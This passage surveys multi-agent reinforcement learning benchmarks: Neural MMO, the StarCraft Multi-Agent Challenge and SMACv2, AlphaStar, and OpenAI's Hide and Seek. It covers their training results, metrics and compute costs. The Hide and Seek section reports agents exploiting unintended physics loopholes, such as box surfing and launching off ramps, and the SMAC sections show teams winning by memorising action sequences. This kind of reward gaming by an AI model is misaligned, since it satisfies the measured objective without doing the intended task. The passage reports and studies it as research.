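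Suarez and colleagues attribute this progression to an autocurriculum, in which competition pushes agents to use more of the game. They ran no comparison without competing agents, and the order could also reflect how hard each skill is to learn. In the last stage, trained fighters reached an average equipment level of only 0.27. Suarez had argued in 2019 that competition is "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself", meaning it produces complex behaviour only where the game already rewards that behaviour.

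The same reward did not produce teamwork when Suarez and colleagues put 128 agents into teams of four with shared rewards. The agents learned nothing significant until the researchers prevented teammates from attacking each other and added a reward for attacking opponents. Even then, the teams merely split into pairs to fight other pairs.

The largest maps were harder still. They measured 1,024 × 1,024 squares, held up to 1,024 agents and ran for 8,192 steps. Suarez and colleagues compared their trained agents with scripted ones, in worlds where each type met only copies of itself:

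| Agent | Mean lifetime, small maps | Mean lifetime, large maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forager | 132 | 356 |
| Scripted forager | 252 | 3,224 |
| Trained fighter | 52 | 57 |
| Scripted fighter | 77 | 426 |

The scripted forager searches a few steps ahead for the best route to food and water, and ignores the other agents. It also has a built-in tendency to head for the centre of the map. That tendency explains little of its advantage on small maps, where the forager still lived 224 steps with the tendency removed. On large maps it lived nine times as long as the trained forager and got an average of 137 squares from its starting point, compared with 10 for the trained forager. Some trained agents explored several hundred squares into the map, but with an average of 10, they must have been exceptions.

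Training on the large maps was unstable, and the agents eventually got worse. When tested on the large maps, fighters trained on small maps survived for 73 steps, compared with 57 for fighters trained on the large ones. These results don't show that a thousand agents are too many to train together, because the large maps also had a longer horizon and each round of training used 512 steps instead of 8,192, presumably to save memory. In 2019, Suarez had found that larger batches of experience always made training more stable.

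Agents needed less variety in their training maps than expected to do well on new ones. Those trained on a single map lived 66 steps there but only 53 on new maps, while those trained on 32 maps did equally well on training and new maps. Suarez and colleagues suggest that 32 maps are enough because agents start all around the edge, so each map offers about 32 quite different starting positions.

### Measuring progress when opponents also improve

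Average reward is a poor measure of progress in a competitive world because it depends on the opponents as much as on the agent. This is easy to see with scripted agents, whose abilities never change. The scripted fighter finds food the same way as the scripted forager and can also fight, so it is strictly more capable. But on small maps the fighter survives only 77 steps among other fighters, while the forager survives 252 among other foragers, because the fighter's opponents are more dangerous.

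When agents in training start to fight, their average lifetime falls for the same reason, so a researcher who watched only the reward would conclude that training had gone wrong.

One remedy is to track several measures at once. In the 2021 experiments, equipment levels kept rising while lifetimes fell. Suarez and colleagues also offer an achievement score, which gives points for milestones such as a first piece of armour or three defeated opponents. Each milestone counts only once per episode, so agents cannot gain points by repeating an easy one. But these measures still depend on the opponents, since three strong agents are harder to defeat than three weak ones.

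Tournaments deal with this more directly. Suarez and colleagues put the agents under test into a world with equal numbers of several scripted agents, run several simulations and rank the policies by average reward. They then use TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, to convert the rankings into a single number. They set the scale so that the scripted fighter scores 1,500 and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 95 percent of the time.

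The ratings ranked the agents in the opposite order from their lifetimes. The scripted forager scored only 900 and the trained fighter 1,150, although the forager lived five times as long among agents of its own type. After Suarez and colleagues made training more stable, the trained fighter reached 1,600, surpassing the scripted fighter.

The scripted opponents stay the same, so ratings from different stages of training are comparable. But they measure skill only against those opponents, and an agent could learn to exploit a script's weaknesses without getting better at the game in general. A single number also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles could occur in Neural MMO, where later versions give the three attack styles rock-paper-scissors advantages over each other. Suarez and colleagues expect that skill ratings may not work for every version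 of the game.

### Competitions and version 2.0

Public competitions provide more varied opponents than a few scripts can. Two Neural MMO competitions in 2022, at the AI conferences IJCAI and NeurIPS, together drew more than 1,200 participants and 3,500 submissions. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) describes the NeurIPS competition, which had 128 agents in 16 teams. It added trading and a fog inspired by battle-royale games, and allowed both scripted and trained agents.

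According to Suárez and colleagues, even the best entries did not learn to use all the game's systems, and agents within a team specialised very little. They blame the goal of survival, which always favours a few dominant strategies. Version 2.0 therefore lets researchers set other goals. A task consists of one or more *predicates*, short functions that check the state of the game and return a number from 0 to 1. The agent completes the task when the result reaches 1, and lower values can serve as rewards for partial progress. One example task requires a certain number of team members to have a full set of equipment at a given level.

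*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez et al., 2025) describes a test of this system. Each agent received a task at the start of an episode and had to complete it on an unfamiliar map among unfamiliar opponents. A language model had turned each task's program code into a list of numbers that the policy could use as input. There were 1,297 training tasks and 63 harder evaluation tasks, with very little exact overlap. Training was limited to the equivalent of eight hours on one A100 data-centre graphics card and 12 processor cores.

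The best entry completed 25.2 percent of the evaluation tasks, compared with 6.4 percent for the organisers' baseline. The organisers declared a tie between the top two entries because their scores differed by a third of a percentage point.

These scores again depended on the opponents. In a preliminary round, a single policy controlled all 128 agents, and the best entry completed only 17.1 percent. In the final, nine policies shared each world, with 14 agents each, and the best entry's lead over the baseline grew from 2.9 times to 3.9 times. Choe and colleagues attribute this to strong agents getting in each other's way when they meet only copies of themselves. The final also used far more maps, which may account for part of the change.

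Changing the goal had little effect on the ranking. Across 86 submissions, the correlation between rank by tasks completed and rank by average lifetime was 0.91. Most tasks require an agent to stay alive, so the competition may still have measured survival more than the range of skills it was meant to test.

Both winning solutions trained on over 1,000 maps instead of 128 and stopped agents from giving away items and gold, but they had little else in common. One team kept a reward for trying new kinds of event and found it clearly useful, while the other dropped it as unhelpful. Only one used a network with memory. A lower-ranked entry beat the baseline despite a bug that rewarded agents for dying. Luck also affected the results because training time was so short, and one of the top five entries scored slightly lower when the organisers retrained it.

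The competition also showed that the agent count applies only at the start of an episode. Many agents died early, and often only about a tenth were still alive in the last quarter. Standard training software fills the places of dead agents with zeros, which made learning unstable until the organisers changed the software to leave out this padding.

### Meta MMO and the rewrite in C

Later work has concentrated on speed. Choe, Sullivan and Suárez (2024) built Meta MMO, a collection of smaller free-for-all and team games that use parts of Neural MMO, and trained a single network to play several of them. *Meta MMO*, the release announcement by Suárez, Sullivan and kywch (2024), reports that training is up to three times faster than in version 2.0, fast enough for a billion steps on a gaming desktop.

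Suarez then rebuilt the game for PufferLib, the training library from his company, PufferAI. Neural MMO 3 supports hundreds to thousands of agents and keeps foraging, combat, levels, equipment and trade. It is written in C, which takes more manual work than Python but runs much faster. Suarez reports more than a million steps per second on one core of a high-end desktop processor, compared with 2,400 for version 2.0. PufferAI says it counts agent-steps.

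With the next release, PufferLib 3.0, he trained agents in Neural MMO 3 for 640 billion steps in 3 days and 8 hours on six RTX 4090 cards. That is about 2.2 million steps per second, or 370,000 per card. A single core can simulate the game faster than that, so the neural networks now probably limit training speed more than the game does. PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* gives a training speed of 500,000 to a million steps per second for networks of two to three million parameters.

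The library has since dropped Python and third-party environments because, according to PufferAI's documentation for version 5.0, they were at least 100 times slower. Neural MMO 2.0 is in Python, so researchers who want to repeat its 2023 competition need older software. The competition's code and the winning policies remain available under the MIT licence.

The extra speed lets researchers revisit the weak results of earlier versions. When the organisers retrained the top entries of the 2023 competition, each trained on 15 to 22 million steps. The largest run in Neural MMO 3 had about 30,000 times as much experience. Earlier agents that failed to cooperate in teams or to survive on large maps may have had too little practice, or they may have needed better learning methods. Suarez reports how fast the new run was but not how well its agents played, so it is still unclear which explanation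 is right.

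## The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge: small teams in a commercial game

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) uses teams of 2 to 27 learning agents, far fewer than Neural MMO, but it runs inside a commercial game. In StarCraft II, a strategy game by Blizzard Entertainment, players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies to destroy their opponents. Players call this large-scale planning macromanagement, and the control of individual units in a fight micromanagement. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) built SMAC from micromanagement alone. They wanted a common test for cooperative learning because researchers often invented their own toy problems, sometimes tuned to the algorithm they were proposing.

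### What remains of the game

A separate agent controls each unit on SMAC's learning team. The agents share a reward and cannot send messages. SMAC is meant for centralised training with decentralised execution. The game's built-in script controls the opposing army and orders it to attack as soon as the battle begins. The learning team wins if it kills every opponent before time runs out.

An agent observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of each unit within a range of 9. It cannot distinguish a dead teammate from one outside this range. It can attack only enemies within a range of 6, so it usually has to approach before firing.

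An agent can move in four directions, stop or attack a particular enemy, and a dead agent can only do nothing. That makes six actions plus one for each enemy, or 7 against one enemy and 70 against 64. A mask, which is a list of the currently valid actions, prevents agents from choosing impossible ones. The team earns points for the damage it deals, 10 more for each kill and 200 for winning. SMAC scales these points so that a team can earn at most about 20 in one battle.

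SMAC leaves out much of StarCraft II. It has no resources, no buildings and no choice of which army to raise. The agents receive numbers straight from the game engine, so they don't have to interpret images or move a camera. Idle units in StarCraft II normally fire back when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues disabled this behavior for the learning team, whose units do nothing until their agents give an order, but kept it for the scripted opponents. All agents have the same sight and shooting ranges, although these ranges vary between units in the real game.

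SMAC keeps the game's combat rules, including the effects of terrain, shields, armour types and the delay between shots. It is therefore realistic only in that it follows part of a real game's rules exactly. Samvelyan and colleagues say they did not intend it for training agents to play the full game.

### Three Stalkers against five Zealots

In the battle 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which fight hand to hand and beat Stalkers at close range. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the agents controlling the Stalkers can win only by learning to *kite*, which means alternately retreating and firing so that the Zealots chase them without landing many blows.

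A Stalker can observe a Zealot at a distance of 8 but cannot attack it until it comes within 6, and after each shot the Stalker has to wait before firing again. If it stands still, the Zealots catch up, so it should walk away during the delay, then stop and fire, a tactic called kiting. The three Stalkers should also concentrate their fire on one Zealot, because a wounded Zealot does full damage until it dies. Each Stalker has 11 actions, which gives the team 1,331 joint actions per step, and the team has to keep kiting for at least 100 steps.

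Samvelyan and colleagues found that agents needed a network with memory to learn this, whereas a network without memory did just as well in an easier battle. One likely reason is that agents do not observe the time until their next shot, so they have to remember when they last fired. A simple script that sends the whole team against the nearest enemy won 0 percent of 1,000 battles.

### How QMIX turns individual values into a team value

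A shared reward does not show which agent earned it. Estimating the value of every joint action is impractical because in the largest battle 27 Marines have 36 actions each, or about 10⁴² combinations. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent estimates only the value of its own actions and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Value decomposition networks (VDN) train the agents together by assuming that the team's value is the sum of the individual values.

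QMIX is a more flexible version of VDN, and SMAC's creators used the battles to test it. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works:

1. Each agent's network receives the agent's observation and last action, and estimates a value Qₐ for each action the agent could take.
2. A mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into Q_tot, an estimate of the team's return.
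3. Further networks receive the full state of the battle and set the weights of the mixing network, so that one unit's value can count for more in some situations than in others.
4. The algorithm adjusts all these networks together to reduce the error

(r + γ max Q′_tot − Q_tot)²

where r is the team's reward and Q′_tot is the team value at the next step.

After training, researchers can discard the mixing network, and each agent picks the action with its own highest value. This gives the best joint action according to Q_tot because QMIX imposes a *monotonicity condition*:

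∂Q_tot / ∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent a

Under this condition, raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value, Q_tot. If every agent chooses its highest-valued action, no other joint action gives a higher Q_tot. QMIX enforces the condition by keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative. To find the best joint action for 27 Marines, it compares 27 × 36 = 972 values instead of about 10⁴².

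Rashid and colleagues illustrate the difference between QMIX and VDN with two agents that each choose A or B. The team earns 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. No sum of two individual values fits these rewards, and the closest fit gives the best outcome a value of 6.5 instead of 8. When one agent could first choose between this game and another that always gave a reward of 7, the VDN agents earned 7 and the QMIX agents earned 8.

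QMIX also cannot represent some payoffs exactly. If the team earns 2 when both agents choose A, for example, each agent's best choice becomes whichever action its teammate chooses. The monotonicity condition does not allow this, because it requires each agent to rank its actions without knowing what its teammates are choosing at the same moment. QMIX still finds the actions that earn 8 in this example, but in other games the restriction can prevent it from learning the best policy.

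### First results and their cost

The table gives the percentage of battles won after training, along with the results of the script that attacks the nearest enemy.

| Battle | Learning team | Opponents | IQL | VDN | QMIX | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same | 75 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | 10 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
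| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | 21 | 91 | 97 | 81 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 11 Marines | 34 | 97 | 97 | 12 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | 7 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | the same | 99 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | 49 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | 45 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
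| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

QMIX averaged 65 percent over the 14 battles, VDN 53 percent and IQL 31 percent. COMA, an actor-critic method, averaged 18 percent, slightly less than the script. These scores are slightly inflated because Samvelyan and colleagues used the best median result from the last 250,000 steps of training. They tested each team in 32 battles at a time, so a score of 3 percent can mean a single win.

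Independent learning was sometimes enough even for a large team. In bane_vs_bane, 24 agents trained this way won 99 percent of their battles, more than with QMIX. In corridor, six Zealots have to block a narrow passage together so that the Zerglings cannot surround them, and almost no team learned to do it. Samvelyan and colleagues suspect that in the hardest battles the agents rarely discover the winning tactic by chance.

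The flexibility that QMIX was designed for is not the main reason it succeeds on SMAC. Rashid and colleagues found that the trained mixing networks mostly computed weighted sums. A version limited to weighted sums performed nearly as well, provided that it kept two layers, which made it easier to train. Information about the full state was also very important.

Each training run took 8 to 16 hours on one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Testing one algorithm with five runs on each of the 14 battles takes 70 runs, so the total is

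14 × 5 × (8 to 16 hours) = 560 to 1,120 GPU-hours

or 23 to 47 days on a single card. A single run takes no longer than training on one of MAgent's example games, but far fewer agents share the cost of running the game engine. Samvelyan and colleagues do not report how much of the time the engine took.

### Winning by the clock

SMAC became a standard test, and within a few years the best algorithms won nearly every battle. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) argue in *SMACv2* that many of the battles did not test what SMAC was meant to measure. Each battle always began with the same units in the same places, and the scripted opponents behaved almost the same way every time, so a team could win by memorising a sequence of actions.

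To test this, Ellis and colleagues trained policies that received only the current step number and the agent's identity. They used QMIX and multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), which adjusts the policies directly and uses the full state only to evaluate them during training. In 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane, the restricted MAPPO policies did as well as policies with full observations. They also won often in 27m_vs_30m, although policies with full observations did much better. With QMIX, restricted policies also performed well in 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2. Neither algorithm learned a good restricted policy in 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z or 5m_vs_6m.

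These policies still got some information about the battle from the mask of valid actions, which shows which enemies are within shooting range. This may have helped a team correct small departures from its memorised sequence. But when Ellis and colleagues later gave policies the same restricted inputs in battles with random teams and positions, training produced no good policy on any map.

In a second test, Ellis and colleagues measured how much the team values learned by QMIX depended on what was happening in the battle. They trained new networks to predict these values with some of the information hidden. Even with every feature of the units hidden, the typical error was 5 to 10 percent of the average value for most of the battle and peaked at about 15 percent. Hiding all of these features raised the error by at most 7 percentage points on any map, compared with hiding nothing.

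This is weaker evidence than the first test. The value estimates future reward, and a team that nearly always wins will collect about the same reward each time, even if its agents must watch the enemy closely to win. The restricted policies show more directly that agents can win without most of their observations.

Rashid and colleagues listed randomness among SMAC's features because the enemy's behaviour and the delay between shots vary. The restricted policies show that this variation is too small to matter in many battles. Partial observability also matters little in these battles, since a team that can repeat a fixed sequence of actions doesn't need to know what is hidden from it.

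### Random armies and hidden enemies

SMACv2 uses procedural generation to make memorised sequences useless. At the start of each battle, it draws every unit at random from three types. Two types have a 45 percent chance each, and the third, a special unit such as a healer, has a 10 percent chance. Armies of equal size get the same mix of units. In some battles the armies start at random positions that mirror each other, and in others the learning team starts in the centre with enemies on all sides. SMACv2 is also closer to the commercial game because Ellis and colleagues restored the units' real sight and attack ranges, apart from a minimum attack range of 2.

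There are 15 maps, five for each of StarCraft's three races. Teams have 5, 10 or 20 agents, and on two of each race's five maps they are outnumbered, 10 to 11 or 20 to 23. Ellis and colleagues trained four standard algorithms for ten million steps each, with three runs per map. Win rates were roughly even when the armies were the same size, but very low when the team was outnumbered, especially at 20 against 23. Making both armies larger did not in itself make the battles harder.

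QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, although MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training ended. MAPPO performed almost the same as IPPO, a version in which each agent learns without access to the full state. Centralised training therefore helped MAPPO little, even in a test meant for such training.

Random armies make agents respond to what they observe, but they do not force teammates to depend on each other's information. Ellis and colleagues call hidden information *meaningful* only if one agent has it and another needs it but cannot work it out alone. To create such situations, they added an optional challenge in which six agents fight five enemies. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range. Every other agent gets one random draw, which succeeds with probability p. If the draw fails, that enemy stays invisible to the agent for the rest of the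 battle, even at close range, unless the first agent dies. In that case, the next agent to come within range of the enemy takes the first agent's place, and the others draw again.

The agents also lose the mask of valid actions, which would otherwise reveal the hidden enemies. They still cannot send messages, so they have to infer enemy positions from their teammates' behaviour. With p = 1, when nothing is hidden, QMIX and MAPPO won nearly every battle in some cases. With p = 0 they won few battles, and p = 0.5 was hardly easier. The gap shows that the hidden information matters, so the rule Ellis and colleagues added makes the task a better test of cooperation. It also makes the task less like StarCraft II, where a unit's ability to see an enemy does not depend on which ally saw it first.

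### Scores and criticisms in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both versions. *MAGIC* (2026) presents an algorithm that rewards agents for useful influence on their teammates, and compares it with older algorithms over five runs. The table lists some of its win rates alongside QMIX's original results.

| Battle | QMIX, 2019 | QMIX, 2026 | MAPPO, 2026 | *MAGIC*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 97 | 92 | 94 | 98 |
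| 5m_vs_6m | 70 | 79 | 91 | 96 |
| MMM2 | 69 | 74 | 81 | 87 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 3 | 59 | 71 | 85 |
| corridor | 1 | 48 | 55 | 83 |
| SMACv2, Protoss 5 against 5 | – | 37 | 48 | 67 |

Both QMIX columns nominally use the same algorithm, so the gap between them shows how much results depend on settings and training time. The 2026 figures for QMIX and MAPPO are also surprisingly low, given that Ellis and colleagues had already described both in 2022 as strong on all the original battles. *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) also calls existing methods near-optimal on SMAC. A new algorithm's lead over QMIX in one paper may therefore partly reflect how well the researchers tuned QMIX.

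SMACv2 leaves more room for improvement. *MASTARS* (2026), a study of learning from recorded battles, generated its recordings with QMIX, which did not reach near-perfect play on SMACv2.

It is less clear that SMACv2 fixed the problem of cooperation. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, trained agents on a five-unit SMACv2-style map. Agents with memory did much better than those without it, as Ellis and colleagues intended. But the statistical link between observations and actions was only 22 percent of its maximum, compared with 69 percent in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

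A larger study by the same group found little difference between the two versions. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent's observations and history improve predictions of a teammate's action beyond those based on the teammate's own information. They found an improvement on six of nine original-type maps and two of three SMACv2-type maps, or 67 percent in both cases. The researchers conclude that the redesign may not have increased the flow of private information between agents as intended.

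Three maps are too few to settle the question, and both studies used SMAX, a fast imitation of the battles, instead of StarCraft II. The maps also appear to have had random armies but not the optional rule that hides enemies, the part of SMACv2 that Ellis and colleagues designed to make private information matter. In the 2026 study, memory also improved results on all nine maps of the original type. This is consistent with the earlier finding about memorised sequences, since an agent can use memory to count steps.

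Another criticism concerns SMACv2's reward, which keeps SMAC's points for damage and kills. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the resulting payoffs are nearly monotonic, so they rarely create the situation that QMIX cannot represent, in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. A method designed to overcome this limit won about as many SMACv2 battles as QMIX but collected slightly more reward. The paper argues that reward is the better measure in this case, because it is what the algorithms maximise. But the points exist to help agents learn to win, so if a team collects more of them without winning more often, the reward is flawed.

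Agents trained on one SMAC map cannot play another with different armies, because the number of inputs and actions depends on the units. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle to moving policies between maps. Neural MMO's networks avoid this problem by scoring each target in view, however many there are.

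Some researchers have made new battles instead of new algorithms. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SMAC-Hard+ and SMAC-Comm, a set of battles that emphasise communication. In one SMAC-Comm battle, an Overseer and two Roaches face four Reapers.

### AlphaStar and the full game

SMAC leaves out much of StarCraft II. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which beat professional players in 2019, plays the whole game, from gathering the first resources to the final battle. A single policy commands the entire army, choosing what to do, which units should do it and where. The units have no separate observations and don't need to guess each other's intentions, so each side has only one agent.

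Training still involved many policies. AlphaStar first learned from recordings of human games and then improved through self-play in a league, where some policies had the job of finding weaknesses in others. By DeepMind's account in *Nature*, the league trained 12 policies, each on 32 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), for 44 days. If all of them ran throughout, that comes to

12 × 32 × 44 × 24 ≈ 405,000 TPU-hours

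or several hundred times as many hours as a full test of one algorithm on SMAC. The real difference in computation is larger still, because each of these TPUs is much faster than a GTX 1080 Ti.

### Open code, closed game

Researchers may freely use and change SMAC and SMACv2, which turn StarCraft II into a set of cooperative tasks, under the MIT licence. DeepMind's Python interface to the game has the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The game belongs to Blizzard. Researchers can download a Linux version for free, but they must accept Blizzard's AI and Machine Learning License and do not get the source code. Many researchers still use an old version. The experiments in *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (2025), for example, ran on version 4.10, from 2019.

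Researchers can edit maps, rewards and unit properties. Samvelyan and colleagues, for example, stopped units from automatically firing back. But researchers cannot make the engine faster or move it to a graphics processor, so some have rewritten the combat in imitations such as SMAX and TABX.

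## Hide and Seek: tool use in a physics simulator

Hide and Seek has two to six agents in each world, compared with up to 27 in SMAC. Much of its computation goes into simulating how solid objects move and collide. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues built it at OpenAI to find out whether competition alone would lead agents to use tools, and described it in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They rewarded hiders only for staying hidden and seekers only for finding them. Over hundreds of millions of games, the agents learned to build shelters, use ramps to climb over walls and ride on boxes.

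### The game and what agents observe

Each world has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and some fixed walls, arranged differently in each episode. MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research, computes the motion. An episode lasts 240 steps. The first 96 steps (40 percent) are a preparation phase in which the seekers cannot move and nobody earns reward.

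In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives 1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers receive the opposite. Agents also receive a penalty for straying too far outside the play area. They get no reward for touching objects, and a hider that does something useful in step 10 gets no reward for it before step 97.

Agents are spheres that move by applying a force to their own bodies. They can also turn, grab objects and lock them. Grabbing attaches an agent to the nearest object in front of it, if that object is close enough. Locking fixes an object in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it.

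An agent observes the position, velocity and size of boxes, ramps and other agents only when they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and not behind an obstacle. It also has 30 range sensors, spaced evenly around its body, that measure the distance to the nearest wall or object in each direction.

The agents see no images. Their task is to work out what to do with objects, and images would add the separate problem of recognising them. Rendering the images would also take a lot of compute. One training run took 31.7 billion environment steps, so with an average of four agents per world, the simulator would have had to render about 127 billion images. *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) does use first-person images, but in a much smaller game, built with the Unity engine, that has one hider and one seeker. Only the hider learns, while the seeker follows a fixed script, so the two sides cannot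 drive each other to new strategies.

The policy network in OpenAI's version uses attention to compare the visible objects. This is more manageable than in Neural MMO because there are at most 17 agents and movable objects instead of 225 map squares.

The agents learn through self-play, with centralised training and decentralised execution. They use proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind MAPPO, and all share one policy network. Baker and colleagues found that agents with separate networks also went through every stage of strategy but needed more experience.

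### Six stages of strategy

| Stage | Appeared after about | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | the start of training | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them |
| 2. Shelter building | 25 million episodes | Hiders lock boxes together or against walls |
| 3. Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers climb ramps to get into shelters |
| 4. Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders move the ramps away and lock them |
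| 5. Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers ride on boxes to the shelter |
| 6. Surf defence | more than 380 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before hiding |

Once seekers can chase well, running away is a poor strategy for hiders, because the whole team loses if even one hider is visible. A closed shelter keeps all the hiders out of sight, so the seekers lose every step unless they can get inside, however fast they run.

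A way into the shelter is hard to discover by chance. A seeker has to fetch a ramp, place it against the shelter, run up it and jump in, and it gets no reward for completing only part of this sequence. Seekers needed another 75 million episodes to learn it. Hiders took only about 10 million more to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there, probably because they already knew how to move and lock boxes. Their task was still harder than before, as they now had to secure the ramps and build a shelter within the same 96 steps.

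Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there, but seekers could still climb a locked ramp, though they couldn't move it. After about 380 million episodes, seekers learned to bring a box to the ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box during the preparation phase, so the seekers had nothing to move.

### How the seekers learned to ride on boxes

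When an agent moves, the environment applies an external force to its body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. If the agent is standing on a box and holding it, the force moves both of them. A person standing on a box couldn't drag it this way, because pulling the box forward would push the person backward.

The designers had not foreseen this use of the movement rule. MuJoCo computed the effects of the forces it was given, but the movement force was unrealistic because it worked in mid-air. Two of the six stages, box surfing and the defence against it, therefore depend on a rule that no real robot could follow.

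In its post about the project, OpenAI describes other loopholes that agents found. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, some hiders picked up a box and ran away with it endlessly. Others exploited the way the engine handles contact between objects to push ramps out of the play area. Some seekers discovered that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air.

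Agents are rewarded the same way for these tricks as for intended tool use, so researchers have to watch the games to find the tricks. Whether a trick is a problem depends on the purpose of the experiment. Box surfing is good evidence that agents can discover possibilities their designers missed, but a policy that relies on it would fail on a real robot.

### The cost of reaching stage four

With the default settings, agents reached stage four after 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion frames, in 34 hours. A frame here is an environment step, since 132.3 million episodes of 240 steps make about 31.7 billion. The throughput during training was therefore

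31.7 billion ÷ (34 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 260,000 environment steps per second

or about a million agent-steps per second with four agents per world. At that speed, the 380 million episodes before box surfing would take about four days. The 132.3 million episodes are also more than the roughly 110 million given for stage four in the main account, so the episode counts are only approximate.

In the appendix, Baker and colleagues name OpenAI's training system, Rapid, and mention CPU machines, but do not state how many they used. A later reproduction at Tsinghua University by Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), described in *SRL*, gives a better idea of the hardware required. It used the same environment settings, network and learning parameters. The smallest setup used four A100 graphics cards for learning and about 1,900 processor cores to run the simulation and the policies. With eight RTX 3090 cards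 running the policies, it needed about 480 cores.

With policies running on processors, Mei and colleagues reached stage four up to three times faster than OpenAI had reported, and with policies running on graphics cards, up to five times faster. They credit their more efficient software, which also reduced the number of games needed. But OpenAI's hardware is unknown, so some of the speed-up may come from more or faster machines. The simulation itself can now run much faster. A version in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* exceeds 1.9 million steps per second on one graphics card.

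Larger batches shortened training considerably. Baker and colleagues measure batch size in chunks of 10 steps, so their default of 64,000 chunks contains 640,000 steps. Halving the default to 32,000 chunks had little effect on the number of episodes needed, but runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 never converged, according to the paper. OpenAI's post says only that these runs did not reach stage four "in the allotted number of episodes", so longer training might have been enough. A team limited to small batches might have wrongly concluded that the game had no later stages.

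### Competition compared with curiosity

Baker and colleagues also tested whether agents would learn to use tools without opponents. They used *intrinsic motivation*, which rewards an agent for exploring. In the main version, the algorithm counts the agent's visits to each state and rewards it for reaching rarely visited ones.

The results depended on what counted as a state. At first, it included only the positions of the boxes on the floor, so an agent could earn a reward only by moving a box somewhere new. When the state included everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, they interacted with objects in less meaningful ways, probably because an agent could then reach a new state just by moving itself. OpenAI describes the resulting object movements as seemingly undirected, whereas agents trained by competition built shelters.

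The comparison shows that novelty alone did not produce shelters. It is weaker evidence that competition will scale better to complex environments, because the researchers enlarged the definition of a state within a single environment. The hide-and-seek reward also gives agents a reason to block lines of sight with boxes, whereas an agent rewarded for novelty has no reason to prefer a shelter to any other arrangement of boxes. The judgement that the competitive agents behaved in a more human-like way was qualitative.

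### Five tests of transfer

As in Neural MMO, rewards are a poor guide to progress. Skill ratings can show that a new policy beats an old one, but not which abilities have improved. Baker and colleagues therefore proposed testing agents on separate tasks. They fine-tuned hide-and-seek networks on each task and compared them with networks pretrained with count-based exploration and networks trained from scratch.

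| Test | Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch objects move out of sight and report how many went left or right | Slightly worse than count-based agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock boxes in an order that the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
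| Blueprint construction | Move boxes to marked positions | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as starting from scratch, but slower learning |

OpenAI acknowledges that hide-and-seek training "does not drastically improve performance or convergence time". The result of the shelter test is the most surprising. The hiders had spent most of their training building shelters, but this gave them no advantage when they had to protect a cylinder instead of themselves.

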